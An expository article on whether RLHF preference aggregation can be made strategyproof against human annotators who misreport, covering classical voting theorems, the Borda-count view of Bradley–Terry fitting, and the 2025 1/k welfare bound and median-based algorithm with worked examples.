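# Strategic annotators in RLHF: can preference aggregation be made strategyproof?

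## Annotators as voters: the problem and what was known by 2024

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after the models have learned to predict text from a large body of writing. Annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors, compare a model's answers, and developers then train the model to favor the kinds of answers they prefer.

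Many annotators contribute to one model, and they do not always want the same thing from it. The training procedure acts as a voting rule because it turns their views into a single outcome. Voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by casting a ballot that does not match their real opinion, and an annotator who cares how the model behaves is in a similar position. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has a large literature on which rules allow such strategic voting.

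### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard procedure, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out in detail, has three steps. An annotator first sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The developers pool the answers of all annotators and fit a reward model to them, a function r that gives every response a numerical score. The usual fit assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring response y to response y′ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

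P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

If the two rewards are equal, the annotator is equally likely to pick either response, and if y's reward is higher by 2, the annotator picks y about 88% of the time. The developers look for the rewards that make the observed answers most probable.

In the last step they train the policy, the model's rule for choosing a response to each prompt. The policy π should earn a high reward without drifting far from the model they started with, so they maximise

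average r(x, y) − (1/β) · KL(π, π_base)

where KL is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. With a large β the policy can move a long way, and as Halpern and colleagues warn, a small gap in reward can then shift a large amount of probability from one response to another.

This procedure treats disagreement as noise around one shared opinion, which is reasonable on many tasks. But if two annotators disagree because they have different values, the fitted reward is a compromise between them, and each has an interest in where that compromise falls.

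### What counts as a strategic report

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with ratings from 0 to 10. One annotator thinks a response deserves a 3 and suspects that two others will give it a 6. If the developers average the ratings, the annotator can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting a 0 instead of an honest 3, which brings the result closer to what the annotator believes is right.

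A strategic annotator wants the model to be good by her own standards and lies only when lying helps. A careless annotator's errors serve no purpose, while a saboteur wants to damage the model. Researchers who study sabotage usually assume that some fraction of the data is corrupt and try to limit the harm. A developer can deal with strategic annotators by choosing a procedure under which lying does not help, but this would do nothing about careless or malicious ones. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers annotators who misreport to strengthen a bias or narrative they favour.

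A procedure is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues make this precise for RLHF. Each annotator has a true reward parameter, a vector of weights on the features of a response, and her utility from a policy is the average weighted sum of those features over the policy's responses. Her answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, with her true weights if she is truthful and with weights of her own choosing if she is strategic. Strategyproofness requires that her true weights give her at least as much expected utility as any others, for every possible set of answers from everyone else. A weaker condition, ε-strategyproofness, lets her gain at most ε by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues define lying in terms of weights because an annotator who flips a single answer afterwards may only be correcting a slip.

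### The classical theorems

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a central result in voting theory. It covers rules that take a ranking from each voter and return one winner without using chance. If voters may hold any ranking and at least three outcomes can win, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. With two outcomes, ordinary majority voting is strategyproof, so a vote on one pair of responses is safe. The problem arises when developers combine votes on many pairs. Kleine Buening and colleagues later used the theorem to show that with k annotators, full strategyproofness can reduce welfare by a factor of k.

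Language models choose their responses partly at random, so Gibbard's 1977 theorem about lotteries fits them more closely. Voters again report rankings, but the rule now returns a probability for each outcome, and voters care about their expected utility. Every strategyproof rule of this type is a random mixture of rules in which either only one voter's ballot counts or only two outcomes can ever win. If there are three or more outcomes, and the rule must also never choose an outcome that everybody ranks below some other one, the only rule left is random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and implements that voter's favourite. This is fairer than plain dictatorship, and some later work applies it to language models.

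Both theorems assume that people may hold any preferences. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that their conclusions can fail when preferences are restricted. Suppose the outcome is a number on a line, and each person has an ideal value and likes the outcome less the further it is from that value in either direction. Choosing the median of the reported ideal values is then strategyproof.

If three people's true values are 2, 4 and 9, the mean is 5. The third person can raise it to 9, the result she wants, by reporting 21. But the median is 4 whether she reports 9 or 21. She can move it only by reporting a number below 4, which pulls it further from 9. Likewise, the first person can move it only by reporting a number above 4, which pulls it further from 2. The second person already has her ideal result.

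This protection makes the summary less accurate. The mean minimizes the total squared distance from the true values, which is 26 in this example, against 29 for the median. In the worst case the median's total is twice the minimum, and *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that no strategyproof rule without randomness can guarantee better. The larger difficulty for RLHF is that annotators weigh many features of a response at once, so a policy can't be treated as a point on a line. Moulin's result does not extend to medians over many features without further assumptions.

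### RLHF as a Borda count

What an annotator can gain depends on which voting rule RLHF amounts to. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that scores each option by how many pairwise comparisons it wins across all voters. The mathematics is much older, and Halpern and colleagues trace its core to Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF and saw its implications for incentives.

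At the best fit, a small change in any one response's reward brings no improvement. This requires each response's average chance of winning under the model to equal its average win rate in the data. The predicted average rises with the reward, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward.

To see the incentive, suppose two annotators rank four responses A > B > C > D and a third ranks them B > A > C > D. On each ballot, a response earns one point for each comparison it wins, so the four places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points.

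| Response | All three truthful | Third annotator reports B > C > D > A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 | 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 |
| B | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 |
| C | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| D | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |

With honest reports, A beats B by 8 to 7. After the third annotator's false report, B wins by 7 to 6. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and she lied in two of them, by ranking C and D above A. Her three comparisons involving B, the response she promoted, were all true, so a developer who checked only those would find nothing wrong.

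The lie also lets her express how strongly she feels, which comparisons leave out. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. The grant matters a great deal to the minority, and the majority would need only a moment to read about it. But each person's answer counts the same, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out. A poorer student who ranked every alternative below the grant information, including ones she found useful, would be trying to correct that. Misreporting can therefore come from a legitimate grievance, but annotators without one can misreport in the same way.

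*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that without the penalty for drifting from the original model, RLHF always chooses the response with the highest Borda score, however small its lead. With the penalty, the model shifts towards that response gradually as the lead grows.

The Borda result of Siththaranjan and colleagues holds in an idealised setting, with unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all responses, and a reward model that can give each response any score. In practice, developers often reduce the votes on each pair to a majority verdict before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces a different rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues found in 2025 that if a single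 person labels each comparison, RLHF favours a response that beats every other by majority, which Borda does not always do. In the example above, A still wins all its majority contests after the false report, so the lie would not work under Copeland's rule. Other lies would work in other cases, because Copeland's rule is not a dictatorship and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it too.

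### What the critics of RLHF asked for

By spring 2024, several groups were arguing that RLHF already contains a voting rule and that developers should choose it openly. Abhilash Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) made an early case by applying Kenneth Arrow's and Amartya Sen's impossibility theorems to RLHF. Conitzer and colleagues wanted developers to decide deliberately who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, and developers merge the rankings by a stated rule before fitting a reward model.

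Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied rewards that are weighted sums of features, a common simplification. They proved that the Bradley–Terry fit can then rank b above a even when every annotator prefers a to b, and that it can depart from a ranking that a majority supports on every pair. They designed a rule that is guaranteed to avoid both failures. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, were more cautious about borrowing from elections, because elections have few candidates and every voter can rank them all, whereas RLHF has to score responses that no annotator has seen. They rewrote several of the classical requirements to account for this difference.

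None of this work examined incentives in depth. The properties that Ge and colleagues build into their rule do not limit what an annotator can gain by lying. Conitzer and colleagues discuss incentives in a short section that covers the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and the example of the 0 rating, and they note that using the median would prevent that manipulation. They add that manipulation may be harder for people who know little about the other voters or the rule, but they compare relying on this ignorance to security through obscurity in computing. They also mention the risk that one person takes part under several accounts.

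Dai and Fleisig call strategyproofness "a less pressing concern" for RLHF, because the number of possible responses is very large and the result is a scoring function instead of a single winner. Neither reason is convincing. A reward model generalises, so one false answer can change the scores of many responses that the annotator never saw. And annotators care about the policy that developers train with those scores. In 2025, Kleine Buening and colleagues judged that earlier social-choice work on RLHF had assumed truthful feedback. The gap has not entirely closed, since the 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues has no section on misreporting.

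### Whether people do misreport

A theorem about incentives does not show that anyone acts on them. The closest evidence is a laboratory experiment on regression that Perote and colleagues published in 2015. Regression fits a line to people's reported values, and each person wants the line to pass near her true value. According to Huang and colleagues, participants misreported more under ordinary least squares, where an extreme report pulls the line toward it, than under a strategyproof alternative. This suggests that at least some people respond to the rule they face. Huang and colleagues also cite the clothing chain Zara, which forecast demand partly from store managers' shipment requests. The managers frequently inflated these requests when popular items were scarce.

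The known lies among crowdworkers are of a different kind. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) reports that a substantial number of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, falsely claim a background, experience or device in screening questions to get better-paid work. This shows that people who do annotation-like work will lie when it pays. But their motive is the fee, and a worker who never uses the finished model has little reason to care what it learns.

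None of these cases involves an RLHF annotator who gave false preferences to steer a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues base their argument on what annotators might do, and Dai and Fleisig suspect that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases are more common than strategic answers. The risk is probably greatest when annotators have a stake in the result, such as when a company collects feedback from its own users or asks the public to help decide how a model treats a political subject.

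### Whether there is a true preference to report

The definition of strategyproofness assumes that each annotator has a true preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Position*. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and often form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this behavior in two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, by comparing each annotator's scores for identical or similar items. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

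When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The errors did not cancel out, because the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as the explanation, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

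These results call for some caution because they come from numerical ratings, and, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept, choosing between two concrete answers can be easier. Four of the seven pairs of similar prompts in PluriHarms also differed in how harmful they were, so some of the gaps there are legitimate. On the three pairs that matched in meaning, 29% of the ratings still differed by more than 15 points. The 18.6% figure shows how much depends on who stays in the pool. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering leads to a better reward model.

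If an annotator has no stable preference, her honest answers are partly noise, and there is no stable preference for a strategyproof rule to elicit. Filtering out inconsistent annotators could give strategic ones more influence, because someone who consistently reports a false position would pass the filter while some honest but hesitant people would be removed.

What counts as a false report also depends on the annotator's job. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, supply independent evidence about some fact, or hold authority to decide as representatives of the public. Annotators for OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early and influential use of RLHF, had the first role. Its designers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they tended to reject prospective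 annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. An annotator in this role who gives her sincere personal opinion may be doing the job badly, and the designers are free to overrule her. When an annotator's role is to supply evidence, a false report is false testimony, which the designers can sometimes check against the facts.

An annotator is much like a voter, and a false report much like a tactical ballot, only in the third role. Coyne finds that instructions to annotators often leave the role unclear, so people working on the same dataset may be playing different roles. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the annotators are representative of the population whose preferences the model should follow, and they aim to maximise the annotators' average utility.

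## The 2025 theorem on the cost of strategyproof RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved in 2025 that with k annotators, no strategyproof RLHF algorithm, meaning one that protects against false reports, can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable social welfare, their term for the annotators' average utility. They also showed how annotators can manipulate two existing algorithms, and that in one of them a single liar can destroy nearly all of the welfare.

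### The model

Each of the k annotators receives n comparisons. The developers choose the comparisons in advance, so an annotator can influence the model only through her answers. Her reward for a response is a weighted sum of known features, such as length or politeness. The algorithm receives all the answers, grouped by annotator, and returns a policy.

Kleine Buening and colleagues measure a policy's performance in two ways. Its suboptimality is the best achievable social welfare minus the welfare it delivers. Its approximation ratio is the welfare it delivers divided by the best achievable welfare, so a ratio of 1 is perfect.

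Lying means answering according to false weights, not changing single answers, because honest answers are noisy. An annotator whose reward is higher by 2 for one response still picks the other about 12% of the time. If changing single answers counted as lying, an annotator who corrected those picks would be lying.

This definition still does not perfectly separate honest answers from exaggerated ones. If an annotator always picks the response she prefers, she answers as someone with much larger weights would. The definition therefore counts her as exaggerating, even though she never answers against her preference.

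### How annotators can manipulate existing methods

The first algorithm is Pessimistic Social Welfare, which Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2024. It estimates each annotator's weights and picks the policy with the highest total utility, using cautious estimates where data are scarce. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume enough data for perfect estimates, so the caution has no effect in their example. The example has two annotators, with true weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two responses, a with features (1/2, 1/2) and b with features (3/4, 0).

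| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, true weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Annotator 2, true weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 3/4 |
| Annotator 1, false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total as reported | 1/2 | 3/4 |

When the annotators report honestly, the algorithm chooses a. Annotator 1 prefers b, and she gets it by claiming to dislike the second feature, which she does not care about. Her utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while annotator 2's falls from 1/2 to 0.

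The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024 and which is designed to make the worst-off annotator as well off as possible. Suppose annotator 2 now has weights (1/2, 1/2). Response a gives both annotators 1/2, and response b gives them 3/4 and 3/8, so the algorithm picks a. If annotator 1 reports (1, −1), she appears to get nothing from a, so the algorithm moves towards b.

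Kleine Buening and colleagues have it switch to b completely, which is correct only if the policy must always give the same response. A policy that can randomize does better by the algorithm's standard if it gives b with probability 4/7, because both annotators then appear to get a utility of 3/7. Annotator 1's true utility is 9/14, or about 0.64, so she still gains.

Both algorithms treat annotators, or groups of annotators, separately. The usual pipeline pools everyone's comparisons, as Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), so these two examples do not directly apply to it. The Borda example shows that pooling does not prevent manipulation in general. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that pooled training does approach random dictatorship, which is strategyproof, if annotators answer without noise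 and each supplies the same share of the answers to every question. But in their model the trained system chooses between two given options with Bradley–Terry probabilities. A system that seeks out the highest-scoring response can still be manipulated with the lie from the Borda example.

### How much damage one annotator can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed a case in which one lying annotator makes Pessimistic Social Welfare lose almost all of the achievable social welfare. The case has eleven annotators and two responses, a with features (0.99, 0, 0) and b with features (0, 0.1, 0.995). Annotator 1 cares only about the second feature, with a weight of 1. The other ten care only about the first, with a weight of 0.1 each, so nobody cares about the third.

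Response a is worth 0.099 to each of the ten annotators, or 0.99 in total. Response b is worth 0.1 to annotator 1 and nothing to anyone else. If everyone is honest, the algorithm chooses a. But if annotator 1 claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1, then b appears to be worth 0.995 to her, which is just enough to beat 0.99, and the algorithm chooses b. True total utility falls from 0.99 to 0.1, while annotator 1's own utility rises from 0.099 to 0.1.

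These figures are totals. Kleine Buening and colleagues also use totals in this proof, although they define social welfare as an average. Averaged over the eleven annotators, welfare falls from 0.09 to 0.009. Only about a tenth of the welfare remains under either measure, and replacing 0.1 in b's features with a smaller number can make that share arbitrarily small.

The lie would be hard to spot because, in a direct comparison of a and b, annotator 1 would choose b 73% of the time instead of her honest rate of about 52%. In a pooled pipeline, she would have to choose b more often than that to change the result. If all eleven annotators answered this comparison equally often and she always chose b, b's share of the answers would rise from 48% to 52%, which is enough to reverse the result. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof only if honest voters always choose the option they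 prefer, and in this model they sometimes choose the other one.

The example also depends on the other ten staying honest. Their true preferences are weak, but if they too claimed a weight of 1 on the feature they care about, a would appear to be worth 9.9 and would win easily. The result therefore shows what one liar can do among honest people, but it shows little about what happens when everyone exaggerates.

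### The proof of the 1/k bound

Kleine Buening and colleagues turn elections into RLHF problems to show that every strategyproof RLHF algorithm loses some performance. A strategyproof algorithm that can solve these problems also works as a strategyproof voting rule, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem limits what it can do.

An election in which k voters rank m options corresponds to an RLHF problem with one prompt and m possible responses. Each response has its own feature, so an annotator's weight on that feature is her utility from the response. Her utility is 1 for her favourite, 1 − δ for her second choice, and δ(m − j) for the response in place j, from third place down. Because δ is very small, she likes her top two responses almost equally and finds the others nearly worthless.

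The algorithm's response to the prompt is the winner of the election. If a voter could gain by submitting a false ranking, an annotator could gain by answering with the weights that correspond to that ranking. If the algorithm is strategyproof, no annotator can gain this way, so the voting rule is strategyproof too. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, either one voter dictates the result or at most two options can win.

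If only two responses can ever win and all annotators agree that two other responses are the best, the algorithm returns a response that is almost worthless to everyone, so its approximation ratio is close to 0. This step needs at least four responses. The paper instead assumes at least four annotators, which looks like a mistake but doesn't affect the result, because the proof can use as many responses as needed.

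The remaining case is dictatorship. Suppose five annotators each have a different favourite, a₁ to a₅, and share a second choice, b. With δ = 0.01, their utilities are as follows.

| Response | Ann. 1 | Ann. 2 | Ann. 3 | Ann. 4 | Ann. 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.224 |
| a₂ | 0.03 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.218 |
| a₃ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.212 |
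| a₄ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.206 |
| a₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 |
| b | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.990 |

Response b is the best choice, since it gives each annotator only 0.01 less than her favourite would. A dictator would choose her own favourite instead, which lowers the average from 0.99 to between 0.200 and 0.224, depending on which annotator is the dictator. As δ shrinks, the ratio approaches 1/5. An algorithm that chose b here would be open to manipulation in some other case.

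The same construction with k annotators gives a ratio of 1/k. Since the best achievable average is almost 1, the suboptimality approaches (k − 1)/k. The theorem gives the loss in this form, and the 1/k ratio is a corollary.

### Algorithms that involve chance

This argument assumes that the algorithm produces one definite response. But language models sample their responses, and even a deterministic algorithm will give varying results if it learns from a limited number of noisy answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the proof to randomized policies using Gibbard's theorem on lotteries, but the extension has gaps.

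They treat every strategyproof lottery as a mixture of dictatorships and rules under which only two options can win. Gibbard's theorem also allows rules that depend on a single voter's ballot without always choosing her favourite. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, give one example, which tosses a coin between one voter's top two options. She has no reason to lie, since a false ranking could only replace one of them with something worse. In the five-annotator case, this rule returns b half the time and achieves about 0.6 of the best possible welfare, three times what the bound allows.

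*Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) sets out the corollary that leaves only random dictatorship. This corollary would exclude the coin toss, because the toss sometimes selects the voters' second choice even when they all agree. But a strategyproof RLHF algorithm doesn't have to meet the corollary's extra condition, so the gap remains.

Gibbard's theorem also covers only rules that use rankings, while an RLHF algorithm estimates how strong people's preferences are. Turning rankings into weights by a fixed formula doesn't solve this, because it guarantees honesty only for voters whose preferences are exactly as strong as the formula assumes, and the theorem requires that guarantee for every voter. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen noted in 2013 that nobody had characterized the strategyproof lotteries that use preference strengths, and Wojtowicz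 and colleagues still call this an open problem.

The 1/k bound still holds, because it follows from a simpler argument that does not need Gibbard's theorem. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a strategyproof procedure in effect offers each person a menu of outcomes that depends only on other people's reports, then gives her the outcome she likes best. Multiplying all her weights by a hundred does not change which outcome that is, so the procedure cannot take account of how much she has at stake.

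Suppose that each of five annotators values a different response at 0.01 and every other response at 0. The probabilities of the five responses add up to at most 1, so at least one of them has a probability of 0.2 or less. Say it is annotator 1's. Now let her utility from that response rise to 1 while everything else stays the same. Its probability cannot change. If it went up, she could have gained earlier by exaggerating, and if it went down, she could gain now by understating. Total utility is then at most

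0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208

although always giving her response would yield 1. As the other annotators' stakes shrink towards 0, the ratio approaches 1/5. With k annotators and at least k responses it approaches 1/k, and the argument also holds for noisy answers and for algorithms that use preference strengths.

This version relies on one annotator having far more at stake than the rest, which the model permits. Randomization can help more if everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, as they do in the table. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen designed a strategyproof lottery for this case. With probability 3/4 it picks at random from all m options, and otherwise it picks a random voter and chooses at random among roughly her √m favourites. It guarantees at least 0.37/m^(3/4) of the best achievable welfare, however many voters there are. With 100 options and 1,000 voters this is about 1.2%, compared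 with 0.1% for 1/k. But the guarantee shrinks as the options multiply, and a language model has an enormous number of possible responses.

### What the bound means in practice

In an early version of their abstract, Kleine Buening and colleagues wrote that any strategyproof algorithm must do k times worse than the best policy. In the published abstract, they limit this claim to the worst case, which is all the proof supports. If all annotators have the same favourite, even a dictatorship loses nothing. A developer cannot work out from the theorem how much a real group of annotators would lose. That depends on how often they resemble the five in the table, who have conflicting favourites and a compromise that nearly everyone would accept.

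Collecting more comparisons does not help in these cases. Even if the developers knew every number in the table exactly, they could not choose b without giving someone, in some other case, a reason to lie. Recruiting more annotators weakens the guarantee, lowering its ceiling from 20% with five annotators to 0.1% with a thousand.

The loss can exceed a factor of k. A dictatorship can lose nearly all the welfare if the dictator has almost nothing at stake, and random dictatorship can achieve less than 1/k of the optimal welfare when one annotator's favourite harms the others. The bound is therefore a lower bound on a strategyproof algorithm's worst-case loss.

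A strategyproof method reduces welfare even if no annotator would have lied. Pessimistic Social Welfare finds the best policy when people are honest and the data are good, and loses welfare only when someone manipulates it. Since there is no documented case of an RLHF annotator doing so, full strategyproofness doesn't seem worth the lost welfare for most current annotation work. It is easier to justify where annotators have a strong interest in the outcome.

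The proof also requires that annotators can hold any preferences, so it gives every response its own feature. To avoid the bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues narrow the problem, as Moulin did. Their algorithm is based on medians and requires that a policy can adjust each feature independently.

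## Taking the median of annotators' fitted rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, starts by computing a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of each annotator's weights. It involves no payments, but it requires a record of which annotator gave each answer. An annotator can still gain a little by lying, but the gain shrinks as she answers more comparisons. The policy approaches the best achievable one as annotators and comparisons increase, but only for some populations, although Kleine Buening and colleagues claim this without that restriction.

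### How the algorithm works

The algorithm fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each annotator's answers to estimate her weights. It then draws a confidence set around each estimate. This region very probably contains the weights she answered with, and its width is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator.

The algorithm then takes the coordinate-wise median, which is the median of the annotators' weights on each feature separately. Since each annotator's weights could lie anywhere in her confidence set, there are many possible medians. The algorithm rates each policy by its average reward under the median least favourable to that policy, and returns the policy with the highest rating.

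Suppose there are enough data to determine everyone's weights, and three annotators report weights of (1, −2), (0.5, 3) and (−1, 0.2). The median is 0.5 on the first feature and 0.2 on the second. If the first annotator changes her −2 to −20, the median is still (0.5, 0.2). The same lie would have moved the average weight on the second feature from 0.4 to −5.6, so an algorithm that used averages would have penalized that feature, as she wanted.

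The algorithm's pessimism matters when data are scarce. Suppose a policy can set a feature anywhere from −1 to 1, and the feature's median weight could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3. Raising the feature to 1 could give a reward as low as −0.1, and lowering it to −1 could give one as low as −0.3. So the algorithm leaves the feature at 0, where the reward is 0 whatever the weight is.

### The box assumption

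Taking medians over several features does not by itself prevent manipulation. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses, A and B, and each has its own feature, so that an annotator's weights are her utilities for A and B.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The algorithm chooses B. If annotator 1 reports 0 for B instead of 0.6, B's median falls to 0.2 and the algorithm chooses A, which she prefers. Her lie works because the two responses share a fixed total probability, so she can raise A's probability by underreporting her reward for B.

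Kleine Buening and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a policy can set the average of each feature independently. If two features can each average anywhere from −1 to 1, each combination of averages must be achievable by some policy, so the achievable averages form a rectangle, or a box when there are more features. In their impossibility proof, where every response has its own feature, the averages are the probabilities of the responses. These must add up to 1, so a policy can't raise one without lowering another, and the achievable set is a simplex (a triangle for three responses).

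When the achievable feature values form a box, the best policy for a given set of weights sets each feature to its upper limit if its weight is positive and to its lower limit if its weight is negative, so only the signs of the weights matter. With perfect estimates of the reported weights, the algorithm is therefore equivalent to a separate majority vote on each feature, for more of it or less. An annotator who wants more of a feature has no reason to vote for less. Her utility is a sum over the features, so the result on one does not change what she wants on the others. This makes the algorithm exactly strategyproof when the estimates are perfect.

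The feature values a language model can reach probably come close to forming a box for a few matters of style, such as formality and how often it uses lists. They cannot form one for brevity and thoroughness, because no response is both as short and as thorough as possible. The number of extreme combinations also doubles with every feature, from 1,024 for ten features to more than a quadrillion for fifty. The learned features inside a language model typically number in the thousands and overlap. Ordinary RLHF also penalises drift from the original model, which discourages the extreme combinations. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave restricted sets of policies, and rewards that are not weighted sums, to future work.

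The assumption suits a short list of unrelated decisions much better. It holds exactly if each feature concerns a different prompt with two possible answers. This amounts to voting on each query separately, as in the setting Wojtowicz and colleagues study.

### What an annotator can still gain

Real annotators answer a limited number of comparisons, so the algorithm has to work with estimates. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an annotator's gain from lying is at most

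C · κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where k is the number of annotators and C is a constant. Leaving out the logarithm, the gain is of order κ√(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve the limit.

The coverage coefficient κ measures how poorly an annotator's comparisons test the policies the model could adopt. If z is a policy's vector of average features, and Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the feature differences x in her comparisons, then κ is the largest value of √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) over all policies. With a single feature that ranges from −1 to 1, κ is 1 if the responses she compares differ by 1. If they differ by only 0.1, κ is 10, and she must answer a hundred times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. She cannot influence κ, because it does not depend on her answers.

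Exact strategyproofness fails because an annotator's estimated weight can have the wrong sign. Suppose she has a weight of 0.05 on a feature and compares 100 pairs of responses that differ by 1 in it. If she answers honestly, she picks the response she prefers only about 51% of the time, and there is more than a one-in-three chance that she picks it in fewer than half of the pairs. Her estimated weight would then be negative and count as a vote for less of the feature. She can avoid this by exaggerating and always picking the response she prefers. But she gains little, since such errors are likely only on features she hardly cares about.

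Guarantees for learning from a fixed set of comparisons usually require the data to cover only the best policy. Here the data must cover all policies, because strategyproofness has to hold whatever the other annotators report, and their reports could lead the algorithm to any policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that covering the policy that honest answers produce is enough if honesty has to be nearly optimal only when everyone else is honest. This weaker guarantee may suffice for annotators who work separately and have no reason to expect the others to lie.

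### How many comparisons the welfare guarantee needs

A second theorem limits the welfare that the algorithm loses compared with the best policy. If everyone is honest, Kleine Buening and colleagues put the loss at no more than

C · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + C · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where κ* is the coverage of the best policy alone, for the annotator whose data cover it worst. The first term is the cost of using a median where social welfare depends on the mean, and the second comes from errors in estimating the weights. They derive the same limit for annotators who follow a weakly dominant strategy, one that is never worse than any other whatever the rest report.

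More annotators reduce the first term but increase the second. For the whole limit to approach zero, n must grow faster than k²d. With 100 annotators and 10 features, k²d is 100,000 comparisons per annotator, ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage. At one comparison a minute, each annotator would work about 1,670 hours, most of a full-time year.

Coverage can raise the requirement further. If the features vary independently across the comparisons, with a typical difference of 1, and range from −1 to 1 in the policy, then κ* is √d and the requirement becomes k²d², or a million. The constant also grows exponentially with the strength of people's preferences, because someone who almost always picks the same response reveals little about how strongly she prefers it. If rewards can be as large as 5, this multiplies the loss by about 150.

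However, these figures come from an upper limit on the loss, so the algorithm may need far fewer comparisons. By the same formula, the limit for 100 annotators with identical preferences is about 100 times higher than for one annotator, which suggests that the proof is loose. The factor k appears because the proof adds up all the annotators' errors. But if each annotator's estimated weight is within 0.1 of their true weight, the median of the estimates is within 0.1 of the true median, however many annotators there are. Applying this reasoning to each feature reduces the million comparisons to about d³, or 1,000. Kleine Buening and colleagues also note that no RLHF algorithm can guarantee a loss below the order of √(d/n), which does not depend on k.

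The March 2025 version of their paper contains no experiments, so it does not show how the algorithm performs with realistic amounts of data.

### When the median has the wrong sign

The first term of the welfare limit depends on a lemma that the median and mean of the annotators' weights converge to each other as the number of annotators grows. In the March 2025 version, Kleine Buening and colleagues state the lemma for any sub-Gaussian population, a class that includes every population with bounded weights. The lemma is false without symmetry or a similar condition, which they do not require.

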